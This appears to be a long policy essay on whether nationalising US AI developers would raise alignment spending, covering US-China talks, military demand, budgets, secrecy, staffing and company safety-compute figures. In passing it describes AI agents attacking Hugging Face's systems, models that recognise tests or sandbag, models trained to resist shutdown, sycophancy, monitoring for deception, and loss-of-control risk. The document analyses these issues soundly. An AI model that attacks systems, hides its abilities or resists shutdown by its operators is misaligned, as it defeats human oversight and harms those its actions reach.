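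The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no agreement. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American export controls. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

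A channel for incidents is close to what Danzig recommended eight years earlier. If an AI agent from one country broke into a system in the other, officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That would reduce the risk of accidental war, whichever kind of control had failed. Neither government has announced that the talks will include joint alignment research.

### Britain and NATO

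Australia's military partners use three different formulations of human control, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The British defence ministry's 2022 phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", allows the amount of involvement to vary with the weapon and the situation. Britain has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. A ministry directive on "dependable" AI, issued in November 2024, makes named people responsible for the risks of each system.

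NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called governability, under which allies should be able to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted nearly the same principle in 2020. The principle covers stopping a system as well as approving its use, but it relies on users noticing the misbehaviour and being able to switch the system off.

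### Has concern moved money?

The DARPA and IARPA programmes on deceptive inputs, hidden triggers and mathematical guarantees exist largely because defence and intelligence agencies do not trust AI to work reliably under attack. These programmes began before the current concern about superintelligence, and the recent documents have not led to any published increase in their funding.

Much more money is going to autonomous systems. The Senate's defence spending bill would add $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group to develop and buy drones, according to MeriTalk. That is about 11 times the highest estimate of all federal alignment spending over three years. On 30 September Hegseth ordered staff to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army plans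 to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028.

The administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate's bill would give that office the additional job of checking that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts to them.

Some spending is not publicly visible, because manufacturers test weapons under ordinary purchase contracts and Trump's memorandum has a classified annex. Even so, the administration could easily have added money to the office most responsible for reliable behaviour, and it chose to cut the office instead.

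### What commanders are asking for

Commanders have good reasons to distrust AI, but they can often respond without any alignment research by giving a system a narrower task, limiting it to a small area, or not using it. For example, under new Pentagon rules described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, programmers must treat code written by AI as unverified, and a person must approve changes to anything critical to security or safety. A department can follow these rules without knowing why the model wrote the code.

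A weapon buyer's usual question is how often a system fails, and testers have a standard way to answer it. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about

3 ÷ n

so 3,000 clean trials support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand. The method depends on realistic trials and on a system that behaves in combat as it did on the range. A missile does, but a model that recognises a test might not. For ordinary weapons, then, commanders are asking for something narrower than alignment, and a supplier can provide it with better engineering.

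Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. His sample was small, but if the pattern holds beyond these two colleges, suppliers will feel less pressure to make their systems trustworthy than officers' doubts would suggest.

Military demand gets closer to alignment research when the system is an agent with a broad goal. A cyber unit that sent out agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face could end up attacking a neutral country's hospital because the agents judged it a useful route to the target. The unit's commander would want to know what the agents were trying to do and whether they would stop when told, and a pass rate from a test range would not show either. Cyber and planning staffs are therefore the most likely military customers for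 alignment research. But even they would be paying for agents that carry out a commander's intentions, and the same budget would also pay for more capable agents.

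## Would a single national project reduce the pressure to cut safety work?

Merging America's AI developers into one national project would probably reduce the pressure they put on one another to cut safety work. The effect on the race with China is much less certain. Beijing could respond by speeding up or stealing more, and a government that merged the companies to win might refuse to slow down.

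### The case for merging

Suppose that an American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer, a figure in the middle of the range Amodei gives. The argument for merging has four steps:

1. The company can spare two months for extra alignment research. After that, its American rival catches up.
2. The government merges the American developers, so the company has no domestic rival.
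3. The nearest competitor is now Chinese and nine months behind.
4. The merged project can spare nine months, and has every company's researchers and computers to use in that time.

The extra time could raise the safety share a great deal. Suppose a project spends 12 months on ordinary development, with a tenth of its labour on alignment, and then moves everyone to alignment for as long as its lead allows. Its safety share over the whole period is

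(0.1 × 12 + months spared) ÷ (12 + months spared)

or 23% for the company and 49% for the merged project. These are upper limits, since no real project could move every researcher at once, and one that spent its whole lead would end up level with its rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead of this kind. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a tight race would force both sides to abandon caution, while a healthy lead would leave a margin for error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up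 could handle superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Some opponents of a national project accept part of this argument. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI want an international halt, but they say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that merging developers could extend the American lead and give the project more breathing room. It might also make a domestic halt simpler, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

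Merging would also mean fewer chances of disaster. If three companies each had a 5% chance of losing control of a system, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A single project that took the same care would have a 5% chance. But three companies make three attempts at solving alignment, and one that succeeded could share its method. A single project that chose a bad method would have no competitor to show that a better one existed.

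### How China might respond

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, an Oxford research group. They treat the size of the US lead over China as the main influence on how hard the US races. Pooling the companies' chips might speed up American development, which could extend that lead and reduce racing later by giving the US more time to pause.

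Other effects could shrink the lead. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the US did. It might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Theft could erase a lead much faster than competition could. A spy who copied a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would save China most of the effort of building it. If spies had an independent one-in-three chance of stealing from each of three companies, their chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. A single project would give them one target with better protection, but they would have a stronger motive to attack it and could concentrate their effort. Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell which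 effect would be larger, but they think a merger is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive.

Suppose that China's faster development shortens the merged project's nine-month lead by two and a half months and theft shortens it by another one and a half. The remaining five months are still more than the company's two. China would have to shorten the lead by seven months before the merged project had as little time to spare as the company.

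A loss on that scale is possible. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He uses the figures to argue against giving up safety rules for a lead that will not last, and the same concern applies to a merger. But a gap in scores can't be converted precisely into months, and Amodei's more recent estimate suggests that the United States still has a lead.

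China's response also depends on whether it is already racing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think it does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little public sign that Beijing is trying to get there first. They think the risks of a race are losing it, starting a war and losing control of AI. If China is not already racing, an American push to win could start a race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that his essay makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by talking about AI as a national security contest.

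Barnett and Scher share this concern. They expect other countries to see a US national project as a Manhattan Project for AI, which could push China to race or to threaten sabotage. They think Beijing would be less alarmed if private companies carried on as usual. The difference in alarm has probably narrowed since they wrote, because Trump now talks openly about winning AI and has set up a Super Intelligence Force. Chinese officials who have tolerated that might not react much more strongly to a merger of the companies, unless the merged project was plainly military.

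### Would the leaders spend the lead?

A government that justified a merger as necessary to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Forethought considers this especially dangerous in the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most useful.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the company would certainly spend its two months on safety, and that the merged project would spend either its whole lead, with probability *p*, or none of it. Merging then produces more time for alignment on average only if

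lead in months × *p* > 2

| Merged project's lead over China | Chance of a pause needed for merging to help |
|---|---|
| 9 months | more than 22% |
| 5 months | more than 40% |
| 3 months | more than 67% |
| 2 months | no chance is high enough |

Clayton's rejection of a pause suggests that a single national project is unlikely to reduce the pressure to cut safety work under the present administration. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, but they see little concern in this administration about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

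The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. American leaders started it partly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left after learning that the Germans had given up on a bomb, but almost none of his colleagues did the same. The comparison is imperfect because the US was still at war with Japan.

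Companies may not use their leads to pause for safety work either. Anthropic's six-week delay is a single case, and a company two months ahead might well keep going. If that company had an even chance of pausing, the probabilities in the table would fall by half.

Leaders who wanted to pause would also need to know how large their lead was. Barnett and Scher list reasons why testing Chinese models might not show this. A developer or a model can underperform on purpose, a developer can hide abilities behind a password, and nobody has a general way to determine the full extent of a model's abilities. If analysts put the lead at four to fourteen months, a cautious official would probably plan for four.

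### Slowing the domestic race without a merger

The two-month limit applies only if American companies cannot stop at the same time. If a regulator made them all pause together, none would fall behind the others, and the limit would again be the lead over China. The companies would have the same nine months as the merged project and might provoke Beijing less.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring developers to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. They think this kind of regulation is feasible, but admit that good rules are hard to write for such a new field. Congress had not passed any regulation of this kind by the end of November 2026. A regulator that could stop any large training run would have some of the power of a national project's director, but the companies would remain separate and could expose one another's mistakes.

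Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. They will build safer products if customers want safety and can recognize it. A customer can see that a chatbot makes things up, but not whether a more capable system would resist correction, so this incentive is probably weakest for alignment. Developers have asked for binding limits, which suggests that they feel more pressure to cut corners than to improve safety.

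A single national project might not completely end domestic competition, since teams inside it could race one another. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that such a project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much compared with having separate, well-regulated companies.

Governments could also reduce the pressure to cut safety work by sharing alignment methods with their rivals. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods that work. During the Cold War, the US shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A developer that received a working alignment method would lose less of its lead trying to find one.

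### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

Corin Katzke, a co-author of *Soft Nationalization*, and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons people give for racing are also reasons not to race. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race make: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act mainly to survive. They ask what would follow if both were true, without defending either.

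One consequence is that China would have a reason to attack American data centres before a US project succeeded, because superintelligence might let the US disable China's nuclear deterrent. Washington could avoid this danger in three ways, none of them satisfactory:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the US would have no reason to race either.
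- The US might keep its progress secret. This is unlikely, because a rival can monitor energy use, construction and supply chains.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be very close, and the US would have no safety buffer.

A larger American lead gives the project more time for safety work, but it also gives China more reason to attack the project or steal from it, which is a serious problem for the nine-month example. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. This is modest support, because the results of war games depend heavily on their designers' assumptions.

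The second consequence is a greater risk of losing control of AI. Superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if AI improved so quickly that nobody else could keep up. At that speed, researchers would have very little time to develop ways of controlling it, and control methods that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable one. Racing would increase the risk by moving resources from control research to capabilities.

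Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that governments can avoid a race, because each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, both sides score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at *q* should therefore hold back when

10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*)

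which is true whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. An agreement could work even if inspectors were far from certain to catch a cheat.

The result depends on the scores, which Katzke and Futerman chose for illustration. If a government considered losing the race a catastrophe and scored it at −10 instead of 0, it would hold back only if it were at least 58% confident that its rival would too. If it scored winning alone at 10 or more, it would race whatever its rival did. Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake, would presumably choose scores closer to these. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks rational. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, so it goes ahead.

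The assumptions may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing project, especially if its leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Fearon is right, coming second would be less disastrous, and either government would lose less by giving up some of its lead for safety.

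### MIRI's case against a national project

Barnett and Scher doubt that any lead the US could plausibly gain would be long enough to solve the main safety problems, which they think may take years or decades. They think a racing project could solve only the easiest ones. If they are right, a nine-month lead would be little better than a two-month lead.

Nobody knows how much extra time alignment needs. With the leads in the example, a merger makes the difference only if alignment needs more than two months and no more than nine, or no more than five after China responds. A private company would have time for anything shorter without a merger, and even a merged project wouldn't have time for anything longer.

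Barnett and Scher also rated the risks of several ways of governing AI. The table gives three of their ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements. "Bad lock-in" means a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship.

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private developers with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
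| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

They rate the risk of loss of control as high whether or not the US merges its AI developers. A merger would reduce misuse by keeping dangerous models in fewer hands, but they expect it to increase the risk of war.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail, including theft of its technology, war, misalignment and an abuse of power by the people in charge. They assign no probabilities to them. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and the chances were independent, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 0.9⁷, or 48%. Private developers face many of the same dangers, so this figure doesn't show which approach is safer. Barnett and Scher call light regulation untenable as well. They mainly recommend that governments build the means to halt AI development worldwide. A national project could in principle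 switch to a halt if it found its own strategy too dangerous.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging the companies into a single national project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They think its effect on the race with China is unclear, but suspect it would make the race worse. They also put the risk of an AI takeover through misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate, so the possible safety gains of a merger count for less in their overall judgement. They would be more favourable to a merger if China lacked the chips to speed up, or if the US government could merge the companies with surprising efficiency.

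Analysts could measure some of the disputed facts by comparing American and Chinese models on the same tests, counting the chips available to each side and estimating how many China can make. Chinese developers' shortage of computing power suggests that Beijing could not easily match a sudden American speed-up, which strengthens the case for a single project. But a speed-up would also give China more reason to steal American models or attack the computers that run them.

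China's response is harder to predict, because officials in Beijing may not yet have decided on one. Signs that China had begun to race would include a merger of its leading developers, unusually large new data centres, and well-known researchers who stopped publishing. If these signs appeared before an American merger, Washington would have less to lose by provoking China. If they appeared only afterwards, the merger would probably have caused some of them, and the US government would struggle to separate the companies again.

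## How would public budgets, secrecy and staffing change what gets researched?

A state project would not need to release models quickly to earn money, which should leave more time for alignment research. But it would depend on yearly votes in Congress for funding, keep its methods secret from outside researchers and probably lose some of the people best able to do the work. The share of its budget spent on safety would also depend on what officials wanted the AI for. Most of this would be true even without foreign competition.

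### The 2026 debate over nationalisation

The 2026 public debate about nationalising AI companies was mostly about wealth and power, and only indirectly about research. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that a public fund would hold the shares, and Americans would receive dividends, voting rights and board seats. Sanders wrote that this would let the government block decisions that could harm people. A government with that power could presumably also demand more alignment work.

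Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing that the government should confiscate AI companies and give their owners nothing. Readers had mistaken his first column for a call to bail the companies out. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Part of his case is that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% yet keeps building it, while the public cannot see into the companies to judge such warnings.

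Ackerman gives a good reason for public control, but not a good reason to expect more alignment research under it. He also objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the security state, but seizing the companies under a defence law would probably bring them closer to it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute disagrees, preferring broad taxes and general regulation. He describes markets as a process of discovery and warns that under public ownership, officials would decide which technical solutions get developed. His point has some force for alignment, because nobody yet knows which methods will work. But markets reveal what customers will pay for, and customers are poor judges of alignment.

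David Sacks also opposes nationalisation, but thinks the companies invited it. He blames their chief executives for hyping AI's enormous risks without explaining its benefits, and wrote that he "could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Sam Altman had invited it more directly, by pitching a government stake to Trump in early 2025. Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned fellow executives in June that nationalisation was gaining momentum. The warnings that justify spending on alignment also justify taking the technology away from its owners, so companies that issue such warnings run a political risk.

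### Money

A frontier company has to earn back the cost of each model quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that companies recover a significant part of that cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). If this window lasts 26 weeks and brings in the same amount each week, delaying the release by one week for more safety work would cost the company about 4% of that income, and a six-week delay would cost 23%. A state project that sold nothing would not lose income by delaying.

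Ball was complaining about government limits on who could use new models. By the same argument, officials who restrict private developers without funding them risk reducing alignment research, because a company that earns less has less to spend on all its research.

When Congress is late with a budget, agencies run on stopgap funding and usually can't start new programmes. In October, a team might discover a new way for models to deceive their testers, but have to wait until spring to hire anyone to study it. Capability work is also easier to defend before appropriators, because a model that finds flaws in enemy software makes a good demonstration, while an alignment test that finds a problem may only give officials a reason not to use the model.

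Cuts are the larger danger. Suppose a project spends $1 billion of its $10 billion budget on alignment, and Congress cuts the total by 5%. If the director spreads the cut evenly, alignment's share stays at 10%. If the director has already signed contracts for chips and electricity, and takes the whole $500 million from alignment, its share falls to 5.3%. The administration proposed cutting the Pentagon's weapons-testing office by two-thirds while it expanded autonomous weapons, which suggests that the second outcome is realistic.

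Partial ownership could leave the commercial pressure in place. If voters came to expect a dividend from Sanders's fund, officials would have the same reason as any investor to want early releases. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes two other proposals. One would distribute profits through publicly held nonvoting shares, and the other would give governments golden shares, with a veto when public safety is threatened. The golden share is the better tool for alignment because it lets a government delay a release without giving it a stake in the revenue.

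A government that bought the AI companies outright might also take on their debts. The conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 AI deals since 2023 that involved roughly $650 billion of borrowing. If Washington became responsible for a tenth of that at 6% interest, it would owe about $4 billion a year in interest, in addition to researchers' pay.

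### Secrecy

Alignment researchers outside the companies already work with partial information. Developers do not publish how they train their best models, but their safety reports on new releases give some hints. A classified project might publish nothing, which would leave university groups studying older or weaker systems whose behaviour might differ from that of the newest ones. This would shrink the field, but the project's own safety share would not reflect the loss because it counts only labour inside the project.

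Researchers in a classified program might learn more than they do now. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to hide their failures from one another, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of its work. In a single classified system, every cleared team could read a full account of each incident and see the intelligence agencies' information about threats. The same number of alignment researchers could get more done because they would not have to rediscover one another's problems.

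Private ownership also keeps information from the public, as Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* argues. Members of Congress with the right access can read classified files, but a company can often refuse to show them its trade secrets. However, an employee who leaks a classified safety problem risks prison, rather than the lawsuit they would risk for leaking a company's.

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models at the time, and the company switched them off for every customer in order to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern. The company believed it was about a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, of which it had received only verbal evidence. If Anthropic's account is accurate,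 officials ordered a developer to act on a flaw without describing it well enough for anyone to fix it. Cleared engineers in a state project could have read the evidence, but officials also had the power to share it in June, and secrecy in weapons programmes has often kept warnings from the engineers who needed them.

### Publishing alignment methods and keeping capabilities secret

One proposal would reduce this damage. The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states should publish the code, training procedures and tests they use for alignment, but keep secret whatever makes their models more powerful. Its argument for helping rivals is similar to that of Rendall and colleagues, and it adds that a state would keep its lead if it published only its alignment methods.

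The essay also proposes an independent authority, similar to NIST, that would decide what counts as an alignment method. Outsiders would have to reproduce the results before anyone deployed a system, developers would have to disclose alignment failures, and international inspectors would check compliance, as they do for nuclear material.

Many alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more useful, so publishing them could help rival states. The essay argues that methods vary in how much capability they add. Tools for looking inside models and tests for bad behaviour add little, so states could publish them in full. For mixed methods, states could remove the sensitive details, and would sometimes have to accept a small loss of advantage.

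That reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with the essay's claim that publishing has no strategic downside. The claim that alignment does not help win wars is also doubtful. Commanders hesitate to use AI they cannot predict, so a method that made models follow instructions reliably would make a rival's army more willing to use them. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for methods that reveal faults, and weaker for methods that improve obedience.

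Outsiders cannot fully reproduce a test of a classified model without access to it, so they would have to try the method on public models and hope that the results also applied to the classified one. Published tests could also end up in the training data for later models, which might then learn to recognise them. A project could keep some tests secret for that reason, but officials could use the same reason to withhold anything embarrassing.

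The essay concedes that agencies would not agree to any of this voluntarily, and relies on legislators to require it before national security exemptions become entrenched. Congress has forced disclosure before, through freedom of information law and inspectors general, although both work least well on classified subjects. Forcing disclosure here would also make it easier for the project to hire. The essay quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who expects that publishing restrictions would lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere.

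### Staff

The June order also showed how security rules could affect staffing. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026), so an alignment researcher without American citizenship could no longer use the models that most needed study.

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium* that the order made it much harder to recruit foreigners, who are a significant share of the companies' best staff. He also thinks a citizens-only rule would be unenforceable, since a spy could hire a disloyal American or fake citizenship papers. If the government nationalised the companies, he thinks it could not run them effectively.

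*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends screening people by the risk they pose instead of excluding them by nationality. Trump's June memorandum on military AI offers companies help with such screening. Pressure for stricter rules has grown since then. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Jay Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake America, but did not allege that a state was behind it.

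Security clearance requirements and government pay would shrink the whole workforce, but they would change the share of researchers working on safety only if alignment researchers left at a different rate from everyone else. If the state took over a company with 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on alignment, the alignment share would stay at 10% as long as both groups lost the same proportion of their staff.

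| Who leaves | Alignment researchers left | All researchers left | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 40% of alignment staff, 20% of others | 60 | 780 | 7.7% |
| 20% of alignment staff, 40% of others | 80 | 620 | 12.9% |

The middle row is plausible because many alignment researchers distrust military uses of AI, and some would refuse to help a government build it faster. The last row is also plausible, since capabilities researchers can probably earn the most elsewhere and some alignment researchers would join because the most dangerous system was there. In both cases the project ends up with fewer alignment researchers than the company had.

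Staff departures would matter less if AI systems did most of the research. With enough computing power, a director could move thousands of AI agents to alignment research in an afternoon, though people would still have to judge whether the agents' work was sound. But a project with a small staff would also have fewer people who might object to what it does. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes a similar point about dictators, who have always depended on workers and enforcers with their own consciences.

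If each member of staff has a 1% chance of speaking out about a serious danger, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^*n*

where *n* is the number of people who know. With 1,000 people this is close to certainty. With 50 it is 39%, and security vetting might well select for people less inclined to speak. One objector may achieve nothing, of course. A small staff would also make it easier for a director who cared about alignment to put half the project on it, since fewer people would resist. The safety share would depend more on one person's judgement, which makes outside oversight of that person more important.

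### Purpose

Officials would probably want a model that obeys. Much alignment research serves that aim, because a commander can't use a model that pursues its own goals or ignores corrections. All of that research counts as alignment under the narrow definition, so a ministry that paid for obedience could truthfully report that a large share of its AI spending went to safety.

Some problems would still get too little attention. Officials might see little reason to fund research on how a model should refuse unlawful orders, since they might be the ones giving those orders. They might also overlook the risk that a model trained to satisfy them learns to tell them what they want to hear, because they would be less likely than others to notice it.

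Shutdown is the hardest case. Armed forces want systems that an enemy cannot switch off, so engineers might train a model to resist shutdown by outsiders. The model would then have to judge who counts as an outsider, and if it mistook its own operators for outsiders, it would resist them too.

Sacks warned that a government AI would "enforce ideological conformity" and move the country toward a Chinese-style social credit system. As in China, a budget for "alignment" could pay for content control as easily as for safety.

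Commercial aims distort alignment research at companies, where some alignment staff work on making chatbots pleasant to use or keeping them from embarrassing the brand. A state project without customers could have those people study whether a model hides its aims instead. Developers do not publish how they divide alignment staff between these two kinds of work, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers this would free.

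## Would a nationalised project spend a larger share on alignment than private labs do?

A nationalised project set up to win a race would probably spend a smaller share on alignment than private developers do. A project with a legal minimum for alignment could spend a larger share, because the private share appears to be modest. Outsiders cannot say exactly what private developers spend, since none at the frontier appears to publish its safety share and the figures that companies do release measure different things.

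### What developers say they spend

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in September 2026 that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The figure comes from Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. It covers only the resources moved, not any already used for safety work, so it does not show the total share.

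Much of the transfer may be monitoring, in which automated systems watch a model's actions and reasoning for signs of an attack or deception. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, omits that qualification, so a reader could take it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI runs. If the monitored inference made up a quarter of the company's compute, which is a guess, monitoring would use 5% of the total, enough to account for all of Chen's lower figure. Monitoring can stop an agent from breaking into someone's servers, but finding out why the agent tried requires separate research.

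OpenAI also seems to have started from a low base. According to Newsroom America, the New York Times reported that employees had warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that nobody was properly monitoring the models during training. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI until this autumn, argued in The Atlantic that the company deals with safety problems only once they emerge (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). He was criticising the company's culture, which even much higher spending might not fix.

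Anthropic says that by late November it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If about 150 of its 3,000 technical staff moved (both numbers are guesses), that is 5%. Some will have gone to security, which is not alignment research, and where the company says it has fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems.

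Anthropic will delay its next training run by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin reported that in August Anthropic had seen no need to pause.

A delay raises the safety share only if the researchers and chips it frees go to safety. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. The restriction slowed the most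 dangerous model, as intended, but most of the freed computing power went to other models.

Companies also have commitments that make long delays expensive. An opinion piece in Common Dreams put Anthropic's computing contracts at $518 billion or more over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the fixed part would cost some $41 billion a year, or nearly $5 billion for every six weeks. Anthropic can still use the chips for customers or for alignment experiments during a delay, so it would lose much less than that. The piece predicted that a stock market listing would strengthen the pressure against any pause. Anthropic listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It announced its delay eleven days later, but its new shareholders have not yet seen a bad quarter.

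### The 20% that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. This is still the best-known numerical promise any developer has made about alignment.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of the company's 2023 level, while the company's total was growing fast. If that total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been little more than 1% of it after four years.

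The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it soon afterwards, as OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI’s research* recounts. Leike wrote that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups, so some of it presumably continued.

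Teams at OpenAI still compete for chips. In early 2026, ten current and former employees said the company was moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Researchers applied to senior executives for computing credits, and those outside the language-model teams often got none or too few to test their ideas (The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026)). Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute. That category could include alignment, but most of it probably aims to make models more capable.

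| Developer and date | What it reported | Measured in | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% promised, over four years | Compute secured by that date | Alignment of superintelligence |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% overhead | Inference compute being monitored | Monitoring only |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5% to 10% moved from training | Computing resources | Safety work, including monitoring |
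| Anthropic, November 2026 | Dozens of staff moved, over 100 more moving | People | Alignment, security, monitoring, safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least six weeks' delay | Time | Alignment and security |

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. None is a safety share, which counts work by both people and AI systems.

That difference can be large. OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. In a company with the same overall ratio and 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on alignment, alignment staff who used agents half as much as their colleagues would account for 10% of the people but only about 6.4% of the combined labour. An agent-workday measures running time and may be worth less than a person's day, so the true gap could be smaller. But if a government asked developers to report only headcount, alignment's actual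 share of labour could be about a third lower than the reported share.

### Does public ownership make hazardous facilities safer?

No country has nationalised a frontier AI developer, so the closest evidence on the effects of ownership comes from other hazardous industries. The best studies measure accidents and rule violations, not spending.

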